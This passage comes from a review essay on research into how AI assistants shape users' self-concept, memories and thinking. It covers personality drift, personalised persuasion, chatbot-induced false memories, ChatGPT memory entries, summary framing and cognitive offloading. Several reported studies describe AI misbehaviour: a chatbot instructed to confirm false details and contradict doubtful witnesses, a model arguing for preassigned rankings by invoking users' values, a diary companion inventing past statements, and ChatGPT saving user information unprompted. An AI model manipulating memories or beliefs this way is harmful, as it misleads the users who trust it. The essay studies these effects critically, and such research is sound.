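People can also come to see themselves differently without being told anything about themselves. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this with 92 American adults in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*. Participants rated how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%, chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, and then rated themselves again. The researchers randomly assigned half to discuss personal topics, such as what they would do if time and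 money were no object. The other half discussed topics such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

To find out what the AI was "like", the researchers had GPT-4o complete the same 20 ratings 100 times and averaged the results. They measured the distance between a person and the AI by adding up the gaps across all the traits:

D = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

Here s is the person's rating of a trait, a is the AI's rating of the same trait, and a full-scale gap on one trait counts as 1. If D is smaller after the conversation than before, the person's self-description has moved towards the AI's.

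In the group that discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83. This is a drop from about 21 points to about 19 per trait, averaged over 20 traits rated on 100-point sliders. In the other group, the distance fell from 4.55 to 4.38, a drop of less than one point per trait that was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.026).

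Li and colleagues report an effect size of 0.51 for the two groups together, which is medium by the usual conventions, but they calculate it by dividing the average change by how much the changes varied. For the personal group, they also report a small effect of 0.22, which compares the change with how much people differ in their distance from the AI and so gives a better idea of how far someone moved.

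Nearly three quarters of the personal group said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves. The AI also rarely told them what they were like, as only 13 of the 1,919 turns of conversation mentioned any trait on the scale. Li and colleagues think people pick up on a partner's personality from its writing and drift towards that personality, as Welker and colleagues had found in conversations between people. If so, this is an ordinary effect of conversation, but millions of people now have the same partner. Participants in the personal group had also become slightly more similar to one another after the conversations.

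The experiment supports this explanation less firmly than the paper's title suggests. Everyone talked to an AI with the same traits, so the randomisation shows that the topic mattered, not that the AI's personality did. If GPT-4o describes itself as kind, curious and seldom anxious, as assistants tend to, then anyone who feels a little better about herself after talking about her dreams for ten minutes will appear to have become more like the AI. Talking to a sympathetic stranger or writing in a diary might have changed her self-description just as much. A better test would give everyone the same personal topics, but some a warm assistant and others a blunt, gloomy one, and see whether their self-descriptions move in different directions.

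Longer conversations went with larger shifts, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.245), with length accounting for about 6% of the variation in shift size. Participants could choose when to stop after the first five minutes, so those who were enjoying themselves may have talked for longer and also rated themselves more cheerfully afterwards. Greater alignment did go with greater enjoyment. Researchers would have to assign conversation length at random to show that it causes the shift.

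A wish to seem consistent is an unlikely explanation here. Participants had filled in the same form a few minutes earlier, so anyone with that wish would have tried to repeat their answers, which would have hidden a change. That leaves a real change in self-concept or a passing change in how people answered. A person who rates herself two points more cheerful may have a new view of her character, or may just be more cheerful than she was ten minutes ago. Li and colleagues describe the shifts as short-term, and they measured them only once, straight after the conversation.

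People's views of themselves might change more when an AI judges them directly. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which negative feedback from workplace AI made people's self-concept less positive, and criticism from tools that assess faces made people think worse of themselves. An assistant that tells a user "you're someone who avoids conflict" is more like those tools than like a chatbot discussing cats.

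### Advice that uses what it knows about the user

Two studies from September 2026 tested assistants that had personal information about their users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had no personal information, another received summaries of the person's previous sessions, and a third received a written portrait of the person based on a long questionnaire. In the portrait, a high score for "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges".

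Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it changed little. Compared with the plain version, neither personalised version made people feel closer to the model, regret more of what they had told it, or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Closeness and perceived usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups.

After the first session, users of both personalised versions were less willing to take the model's advice than other users. On the first day, the version with a memory had nothing stored, only instructions to personalise, so its users can't have been put off by how much information it had about them.

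Akbulut and colleagues included one measure of how people see themselves, self-efficacy, which is a person's general confidence that she can deal with what comes up. Personalisation had no detectable effect on it. This counts against the fear that a week with a well-informed assistant makes people feel less capable. It is little evidence about self-understanding, because someone could come to believe that her mother had always controlled her without losing confidence in her ability to cope. The researchers didn't ask participants to explain their relationships before and after the study, although it would have been a good opportunity, since 992 people talked almost entirely about those relationships for five days.

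Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, did find an effect on a decision. They asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Each participant then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for an order the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked the companies again. There was no correct answer, since the real market data could support several orders.

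For half the participants, the model tied its arguments to their work, age, income, household and values. It might write, "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The others got the same evidence and sequence of arguments without the personal references. Separately, the researchers varied whether the model matched its style to the participant's personality, but this matching had no reliable effect.

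With personal references, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. The researchers measured change by adding up how many places each company moved, so swapping the top two counts as 2 and the maximum is 4. Personal references increased the average change from 1.02 to 1.72 places. Movement towards the model's ranking rose by less, from 0.98 to 1.48. Some of the extra change therefore didn't bring people closer to the model's view, as one might expect if the personal arguments also made some people reconsider for themselves.

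Participants with the personalised model felt more influenced by it, but they didn't rate it as more correct or trustworthy. Their ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company moved about as far towards the model's favourite as other participants' did (27.6 points compared with 27.4), and their confidence didn't differ significantly. So their decisions changed more clearly than the attitudes behind them. The ranking may be a cruder measure, since a small change of mind can swap two companies that a person had considered nearly equal. Or some people may have given way on the ranking without being much more persuaded.

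Consistency may also have played a part. The model quoted values from a questionnaire that the participants had just filled in. Someone who is told that she prefers things that last, shortly after saying so herself, has a reason to choose the company that fits that description. If she does value stability and had forgotten to apply it, the reminder helped her act on her own values, which is compatible with Raz's idea of a person as part author of her life. But the model had to defend whatever ranking the researchers gave it, and it could connect her love of stability to any of the six possible orders. The same method would work on the man. "You've always put family first" could introduce a case for ringing his sister or for telling her how much she hurt him.

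### When the outside guess may be better

In most of these experiments, the researchers invented the information or chose the interpretation themselves, so the results can't show how often an honest inference would be right. An outsider sometimes knows better. In the choice blindness experiments, for example, the experimenters had a record of which face each person chose, and the person's sincere account of that choice was wrong. A record could help the man too. If his messages showed that he was complaining of feeling off two days before his sister arrived, neither the sofa nor the remark could have started it.

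In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire compared people's self-ratings and their friends' ratings of them with their behavior or test scores. People were better judges of their own anxiety than their friends were, but the friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. She argued that friends can't see most of a person's worrying, and that people's strong wish to be clever biases how they rate themselves. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has read all the man's messages might be a better judge of whether he is curt with his sister than of whether she hurt him.

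Claims that machines can judge people better than people can need careful reading, because accuracy is often measured against the person's own answers. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell reported that a computer model using Facebook Likes judged people's personalities more accurately than their friends did. They measured accuracy mainly by agreement with personality questionnaires that people had filled in about themselves, so a model could at best equal the person on that test. The difficulty is greater for passing feelings, because researchers who try to detect them from bodily signals usually have to ask people what they felt, as Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) do in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*.

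To test whether an assistant knows a man better than he knows himself, researchers would need to compare both of their answers with something else, such as his later behavior. The assistant and the man could each write down whether he resents his sister, and researchers could then see which answer better predicted whether he returned her calls over the next month. The assistant would have to withhold its answer until the month was over, because hearing that he resented her might be enough to stop him calling.

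## Experiments on summaries and memories of one's own life

A year after his sister's visit, the man may remember little of it. If he asks his assistant what happened and it shows him the line "Upset after sister criticised his flat", he will probably start from that line and try to recall the rest. He may remember the sofa, which the line doesn't mention, but he may also remember a quarrel that never took place.

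### How later wording gets into a memory

Since Frederic Bartlett's work in the 1930s, many psychologists have held that people rebuild an event when they remember it. The neuroscientist Requarth (2026) describes in an essay how this happens. Recalling a picnic reactivates some of the brain activity of the picnic itself, and the brain then stores the result again, along with anything that got mixed in, without keeping an untouched original. According to the psychologist Marcia Johnson, whom Requarth quotes, people judge whether a memory is real by how vivid and detailed it seems and whether it fits what they already know, because nothing in the brain marks it as real. Someone can therefore remember a detail but forget that she only read about it.

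In the 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The answers depended on whether the question said that the cars "hit" each other, "collided" or "smashed". People may just have guessed higher after a stronger verb. But in a second experiment, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to say a week later that they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, in which something people learn after an event changes what they report about it.

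### Chatbots and edited pictures in the laboratory

Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of experiment with AI in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of a robbery and randomly divided them into four groups of 50. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false assumption. One of these five mentioned where the robbers had dropped off their car, though they had come on foot.

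One of these three groups answered in a written survey, and another typed answers to a scripted chatbot. The third group talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. The researchers instructed it to confirm the false details and to tell people who rejected them that their answers did not fit the evidence. One participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen one.

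The table shows what share of the five false details people said, on average, that they had seen.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the comments seem to have mattered more than the chat format. An ordinary assistant is not given a list of false details to reinforce, but it may well agree with a user who misremembers. The gap between the last group and the first narrowed over the week, from about 26 percentage points to 16. In the first memory test, everyone answered questions about the false details, which may have been enough to plant some of them.

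Chan and colleagues report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high among people questioned by the commenting chatbot as among people who weren't questioned (1.02 compared with 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3). A person with even one false memory should score at least 1, so the averages must include zeros for people who had none. The doubling therefore partly reflects the fact that more people had false memories. It is also hard to tell how many participants remembered a tattoo and how many only accepted a police chatbot's statement that there was one.

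Pictures can have a similar effect. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs, such as a wedding and an astronaut's portrait. The participants then played Pac-Man, saw one of four versions of the set, and answered questions about the originals. For two of the versions, the researchers had used AI to change 12 of the photographs, for instance by altering a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle.

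People who saw the unedited photographs twice got 18.9% of the questions about those 12 pictures wrong. The error rate was 31.4% for people who saw the edited photographs and 38.7% for people who saw five-second videos made from the edited photographs. For people who saw videos made from the unedited photographs, it was 23.7%, which was not reliably different from the first group's rate. People were also more confident in their false memories after the edited videos (5.41 on a seven-point scale) than after the unedited photographs (4.54).

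All of this happened even though the researchers had labelled the second set "AI-enhanced". The label may have reduced false memories, but the experiment couldn't test this because every group saw it.

A third experiment, by largely the same researchers, comes closer to the man's summary. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read a news article and then either do nothing else, read an AI summary of it, or discuss it with a chatbot. Half of the summaries and half of the chatbot discussions included false statements. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. According to the abstract, the misleading summary increased them too, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could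 easily have missed a modest effect.

### From a stranger's robbery to one's own past

None of these participants had lived through the events they were remembering. They had watched a robbery for two and a half minutes or read about elections in Thailand, and had little reason to notice whether anyone had a tattoo. The man spent four days with his sister, so he would not believe a summary that said she never visited. But he may not have noticed her exact words about the flat either. If a summary says that she "criticised" it, he could remember a harsher sentence than the one she used.

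Researchers have also planted memories of whole events that never happened. In her 1995 "lost in the mall" study, Loftus gave people several true stories from their childhood and an invented one about getting lost in a shopping centre. A quarter came to remember the invented event, and in a larger replication 35% did. Chan and colleagues also describe a joint analysis of eight such studies with 423 people, in which 30.4% formed a false memory and another 23% accepted the event to some degree. The false-memory rate was 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details, the researchers asked people to imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it. An assistant with information about its user could easily supply such details. But the researchers in these studies planned the deception, often interviewed people more than once, and chose childhood events, which people remember badly.

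A person's feelings about the past can change without anyone telling her anything false. The Association for Psychological Science's *Past Imperfect* describes two studies from 2019 in which Lawrence Patihis and colleagues asked 500 people to write about their mothers. Some answered prompts about times when their mother had shown no love or warmth, and others answered positive prompts. The first group remembered less love from childhood and reported less love for their mothers now. The difference lasted four weeks on average and had begun to fade by eight. *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions*, which reanalyses data from earlier experiments, gives the usual explanation that as the memory of a feeling fades, people infer what they felt from what they think of the person today.

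No AI took part, but this is probably the most useful result for judging summaries, because the prompts only influenced which true moments people thought about. A summary that keeps the remark about the flat and drops the cooking influences the man in the same way. If he reads it often, he may remember the visit as less enjoyable than it was.

People also lose track of what came from an AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants came up with ideas and then developed them in writing, with or without AI at each step. When they did both steps alone, they later remembered where the idea came from 92.4% of the time. When the AI helped with the idea but they wrote the text themselves, they were right only 37.7% of the time, presumably because most took the idea to be their own. Similarly, the man might borrow the word "hurt" from a draft, write his own message around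 it, and later remember the word as his own.

The research on people's own photographs has so far been qualitative. For *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) had 12 people edit personal pictures with generative AI and then interviewed them. One woman, who had swapped hats with a friend on a trip, had the AI put her own hat back on her head. She said the result looked so real that years later "I might forget the little story about swapping hats". When she had the AI remove a crowd from a background, it also removed the pier that had helped her recognise the place.

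Eight of the twelve worried that editing could change their memories, but all of them said it had brought back details or associations. An edit may sometimes be more accurate than the photograph. One woman remembered a very hot day, but the picture looked overcast, so she added sunshine. Wu and colleagues did not test anyone's recall, so they can't say whether she was correcting the picture or recording a mistake.

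Loftus gave Requarth an example from her own life. Her family's house burned down when she was in high school, and a magazine printed photographs of it. She has looked at them many times since, and now she remembers only what they show. The photographs were accurate, so they could have narrowed her memory without adding anything false to it. This is one person's impression, and without the magazine she might remember even less.

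### What a summary does to its source

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often AI summaries change the tone of what they summarise. They used a language model to classify texts and their summaries as positive, negative or neutral, and the two classifications differed in 26.42% of cases. To measure emphasis, they divided each text into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle third. Such a summary can make a review that starts with praise and ends in complaints seem more positive than it is.

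An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks the changes down by direction. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. With news interviews, the models mostly made negative texts neutral or neutral texts negative. No model turned positive texts negative, or the reverse, in more than 4% of cases. Most changes were therefore of degree, and some must be classifier errors, since the line between neutral and mildly positive is hard to draw. The models, which included GPT-3.5, were also small or old, and current ones may do better.

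Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared news summaries by 27 models with summaries written by people. They looked for framing, which is shaping how readers see an event through what a summary stresses or omits. People's summaries contained framing too, but the models' summaries often contained more, though the results varied a good deal between models and topics.

Readers seem to follow a summary's tone when it differs sharply from the original's. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that Alessa's team had 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. But the researchers had picked summaries that changed the tone drastically, such as from negative to positive. Such changes were rare in the data from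 the study's earlier version, and the most common change, from positive to neutral, should, if anything, make people less keen to buy. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the effect of the average summary.

The effect of a summary also depends on how much the reader already knows. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, AI summaries of little-known historical events shifted readers' opinions. The researcher expected no such effect for events like the attacks of September 11, because most people already have firm views about them. In the week after the visit, the man is like someone reading about a famous event, but ten years later he may know little more about the visit than the summary tells him.

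### What ChatGPT writes down about people

Assistants now keep summaries of their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT. They came from 65 of the 80 regular users who had requested their data under European privacy law and given it to the researchers; the other 15 had no entries. During a chat, ChatGPT can call an internal tool named "bio", which saves a sentence or so about the user for later conversations. Only 4% of the entries followed a message containing a request such as "remember" or "save". A search for such words will miss some requests, but ChatGPT evidently saved most entries without being asked.

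Fifty-two percent of the entries contained information about the user's mind. Most of these concerned wishes and goals, and 14% concerned emotions. One entry recorded that the user had sometimes been lonely despite having friends and family, and was looking for more companionship.

ChatGPT's entries about users were mostly faithful to what they had said. GPT-4o rated how well each entry was supported, and the researchers largely agreed with a sample of 50 ratings they checked. Users had said 77% of the entries directly or in other words. Another 14% followed logically from what they had said, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from files that users had uploaded, which GPT-4o couldn't see when rating them.

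The paper's headline figure, that 84% of the entries were "directly grounded" in what users said, comes from a cruder test, which measured how many of an entry's words also occurred in the user's history. An entry can reuse a user's words and still change what they meant. The history in this test, and in the ratings above, also included entries that ChatGPT had saved earlier, so a later entry that repeated an earlier error could count as supported.

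The less faithful entries tend to turn a hint into a fact. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, and harmless if it isn't. Turning "my sister's visit was a bit much" into "finds his sister difficult" would matter more. If the 9% of entries with weak or no support were spread evenly, each person would have about three. A user who looked for them could delete all three in a few minutes, if he could still tell which ones were wrong.

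These were separate entries of the older kind, and the running account that ChatGPT now writes in the background could be either more or less accurate than they were. Omissions can also carry over when each summary builds on the last. In their personalisation experiment, Akbulut and colleagues had a model write each new summary from the previous summary and the latest conversation, so anything the first summary left out could return only if the user brought it up again.

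### Two faithful lines

An entry can be faithful and still mislead, because it has to be short. Suppose the man's diary says eight things about the visit:

- They cooked together every evening.
- They laughed about a childhood holiday.
- She did the washing-up.
- He slept badly on the sofa.
- She spent most of Saturday on the phone.
- She said his flat looked like a student's.
- He was relieved when she left.
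- An hour later he missed her.

If a two-line summary has room for four of these, there are 70 ways to choose them, and every summary would be true. One reads: "He slept badly on the sofa, and she spent most of Saturday on the phone. She said his flat looked like a student's, and he was relieved when she left." Another reads: "They cooked together every evening and laughed about a childhood holiday. She did the washing-up, and he missed her an hour after she left." Both would get the top rating on Dash's scale.

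A careful assistant would take two items from each side, perhaps the cooking and the holiday, then the sofa and the remark. That is fair, but it leaves out that he was relieved to see her go and then missed her, which may reveal more about how he feels than anything else on the list. The assistant could instead write "A mostly enjoyable visit with some tension". This covers everything, but it has no details to help him remember the visit or judge whether "tension" is the right word.

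He would forget most of these details even without a summary. The assistant can easily avoid the problem by keeping the diary entry and linking the summary to it. Heersmink's point that records help people reliably remember their past applies best to a record like that.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have had people read summaries of their own diaries, meetings or conversations and later tested what they remember of the original. Such a study would test how summaries affect people's memories of their own lives.

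*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) came close to such an experiment. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people kept a diary by chatting with an AI companion called Luke. Before each session, they could read AI summaries of their earlier conversations. The researchers varied how much of the past Luke could draw on, but this didn't affect how satisfied people were.

Sumida and colleagues also collected 72 moments at which a diarist had referred back to something, and tested how the model responded. Even with every earlier message available, it made something up in 23.6% of its replies. The model could therefore give a diarist a false account of what she had told it. The study did not test what the diarists themselves remembered.

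A similar study could do so with few changes. For each diary entry, a computer would decide at random whether the writer later rereads the entry, reads an AI summary of it, or sees neither. Some summaries would favour the pleasant parts and others the unpleasant parts, but none would contain anything false. Three months later, the researchers would ask the writers what happened on those days, how they had felt and why, and compare the answers with the entries. If people who had read gloomy summaries remembered the same events but explained them differently, their understanding of themselves would have changed but their memory of the facts would not. The researchers would need the days on which the writer saw neither text as a comparison, because even a slanted summary may help her remember more than she would have without one.

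## Studies of handing thinking over to a tool

A man who relies on a two-line summary of a visit instead of his memory has handed over part of the work of remembering. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) reviews research on such habits, from setting a phone reminder to tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

### Why people hand work over

Risko and Gilbert explain offloading partly by how demanding a task would be without help and partly by how well people think they would do it. But people can misjudge their own abilities, according to *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, a Neuroscience News summary of the paper. They may then hand over work they could easily have done themselves.

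Later experiments support this. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, even after accounting for their actual memory ability. In *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, 600 people did a task in which reminders helped them but earned them fewer points. On average, they slightly underestimated their memory and used reminders slightly too often. The link between low confidence and extra reminders was weak (r = −0.2).

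The man may likewise ask an assistant what he feels because he thinks he is bad at recognizing his feelings, though he may be no worse at it than his friends. He could test his memory by shopping without a list and counting what he forgot, but he has no similar way to test his insight into his moods.

People also tend to trust what they have stored. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019), Risko, Kelly and colleagues let people save information for a memory task, then secretly inserted items into it. People rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the inserted items as real.

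### Producing words and reading them

In 1978, Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf had people produce words from a cue and a rule, such as a word that starts with "f" and means "rapid". People remembered these words better than words they had only read. Psychologists call this the generation effect. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites an analysis of 86 studies that found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

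The generation effect is larger when the same people produce some words and read others (0.50) than when separate groups do each (0.28), as Grudzien and Unsworth (2025) report in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*. This may be because people concentrate on the words they have to produce and neglect the rest. If so, someone who types half a message and accepts an assistant's wording for the other half will remember the assistant's half less well, partly because they concentrated on their own.

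Someone who carefully checks each suggestion from a tool may still remember less than if he had produced the words himself. Grudzien and Unsworth describe an experiment in which some people produced a word to fit a sentence while others judged whether a given word fitted. Both groups had to think about the meaning, but those who produced the word remembered more. In their own four experiments, Grudzien and Unsworth found that people's pupils widened more when they produced words, which is a sign of effort. Effort explained only part of the difference in memory.

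These experiments mostly test memory for single words. They give reason to expect that the man will remember "hurt" better if he thought of it himself, but that would be true even if it was the wrong word.

### The search-engine studies

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner made offloading famous in 2011 with "Google Effects on Memory". In one experiment, people typed trivia into a computer, and those who expected the computer to save their entries remembered less than those who expected it to erase them. In another, people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, perhaps because the questions had made them think of looking things up.

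The colour-naming result failed to replicate when a large project repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The result about saving has held up better, though Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that it depends on people trusting the computer to save their work. In a short review, *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) say there is considerable evidence that people remember less of what they can store elsewhere, at least partly because they make less effort to learn it.

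In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge. People who had looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, then rated their ability to explain unrelated things more highly than people who had not searched. Eliseev and Marsh replicated this in 2023. But Ferguson, McLean and Risko found that people with internet access were less willing to answer general-knowledge questions, so access can also make people more cautious about what they know. A useful further study would test whether someone who has just read a good explanation of his bad mood also overrates his ability to explain his next bad mood.

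### Essays written with ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of offloading thinking to a language model. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays over several months and had 20 minutes for each. The essay questions included whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. Scalp electrodes recorded the participants' brain activity, and an interviewer then asked them to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written.

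After the first essay, none of the 18 ChatGPT users could quote from it correctly, compared with 15 of the 18 search users and 16 of the 18 people without tools. The gap shrank once people knew they would be asked. Fourteen ChatGPT users quoted correctly after the second essay and 12 after the third, compared with 16 in each of the other groups. Half of the ChatGPT users said the first essay was entirely their own and three said none of it was, but 14 said the second was entirely their own.

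Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which they switched conditions and chose a topic they had written about before. Seven of the nine who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted correctly from their essays, compared with one of the nine who switched from writing alone to ChatGPT. Poor recall seems to have depended on which tool people used that day. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that months of using ChatGPT had damaged participants' ability to remember their own writing.

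A more worrying result from the same session was that only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised the three topics they had chosen in earlier sessions, while all nine people who had written alone recognised theirs. Participants had spent 20 minutes on each topic, and many had picked topics related to their own experiences.

The brain recordings attracted the most attention. Kosmyna and colleagues calculated how strongly the signal at one electrode influenced the signal at another. This connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in ChatGPT users. When the ChatGPT users wrote without tools in the fourth session, their connectivity was higher than the unaided group's had been in its first session but lower than that group's peak in the earlier sessions. They therefore resembled people who had missed some practice more than people who had lost an ability.

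Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that the design needed about 159 people. They also point out that the original paper limited its analysis to 1,000 statistical tests of electrode pairs without explaining the selection, and that it gives contradictory accounts of the quoting results from the fourth session. Weaker connectivity might reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. The search users, who also relied on a tool, could quote their essays as well as anyone else in the study.

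Their most useful criticism here is that quoting a sentence is a poor test of understanding. The interviewers also asked people to summarise their main arguments, which would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report the results.

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Zhi, Kumar and Lee summarise the main result in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026): workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. This fits Risko and Gilbert's account, but people may hand easy tasks to an AI because those tasks need little thought. People may also be poor judges of their own thinking. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their critical thinking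 hardly varied with how they had used a chatbot, even though the quality of their essays did.

### How people do when the AI is gone

Randomised experiments with a test afterwards give better evidence about lost ability. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access did 48% better on the practice problems and 17% worse in a later exam without AI. In another trial, André Barcaui tested college students after a longer interval. Those who had used a chatbot to research a presentation remembered less about the topic 45 days later than those who had studied in the usual way (Dolan, *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, 2026).

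Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found these effects within 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 beside the problems and could type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

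| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the gap because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems. Weak students could reach three with an AI's help, so the AI group kept some who would have been excluded without it. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before anyone could use the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

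Participants lost no money for skipping a problem or getting it wrong, so the results may partly reflect annoyance at losing a convenient tool. The comparison groups had also just practised the same kind of problem alone, so people who used the AI may have missed an improvement without getting any worse. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

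The nearest thing to evidence that people lose a skill they already had comes from medicine. Cash and colleagues describe a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, since the researchers couldn't randomise the date. Cash and colleagues conclude that people will probably lose particular skills they stop practising, but that basic capacities such as working memory are likely to be more resilient.

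Working out why one feels off is probably more like a skill, since people get better at it with practice and with the right words. Cash's argument would then apply to it. But detecting adenomas differs in that it has a right answer, and these doctors had done it for a living.

### Thinking first, and getting questions instead of answers

The effects depend on what kind of help people get and when. Zhi and colleagues had 393 people play city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. Some had a chatbot for only the first third of the time, some for only the last third, some throughout, and some not at all.

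People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had only ten minutes, but the pattern reversed when they had 30.

| When people had the chatbot (30-minute task) | Essay score | Documents recalled, out of 7 | One-sidedness | Factual statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 4.51 | 2.23 | 3.79 | 54.6% |
| Throughout | 4.71 | 2.03 | 3.34 | 59.4% |
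| Last ten minutes | 5.77 | 2.56 | 3.42 | 55.4% |
| Never | 5.76 | 2.99 | 4.41 | 57.9% |

People who started alone and got the chatbot late wrote essays as good as those of people who never had it. Their essays were also less one-sided, meaning that the number of arguments for the offer was closer to the number against it. Eight of them had at first argued only against the offer, and later added on average about two arguments for it that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. The people who got the chatbot late had also put in some effort, since people who started alone went back to the documents more when they had more time. Their recall was between that of people with no chatbot and that of people who had one throughout, and not reliably different from either.

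The differences in essay scores between any two groups given 30 minutes could be due to chance, but the reversal between short and long tasks was clear. Zhi and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which students learned more mathematics if they tried a problem before seeing the AI's explanation, and people's stories were more original if they got the AI only in the second half of the task.

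For the man, thinking first would mean writing down his own view of the visit before he asks the assistant. If he has already decided it was all his sister's fault, the assistant could remind him of the cooking. This assumes the assistant offers the other side, as the chatbot did when people asked whether to accept the company's offer. An assistant that agrees with whatever he has written would make him more one-sided.

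Another approach is for the AI to ask questions or give hints. Bastani and colleagues gave some students a tutor that probed what they knew and offered hints instead of solutions. These students did no worse in the exam than students without AI, but apparently no better. In Liu's second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for hints solved 76% of the final problems, about the same as people without AI, while those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues reported that people were better at spotting faulty logic when an AI asked them a question about the argument than when it explained the flaw.

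A mathematics tutor can ask good questions because it has the answer. If an assistant asks the man "What did she do that hurt you?", the question presupposes that she hurt him. Asking "What do you remember most from the visit?" would leave more of the thinking to him.

People can learn from some ready-made text. Cash and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that people can write better on their own after using AI output as an example to imitate. Someone who reads several precise descriptions of moods might also get better at describing their own.

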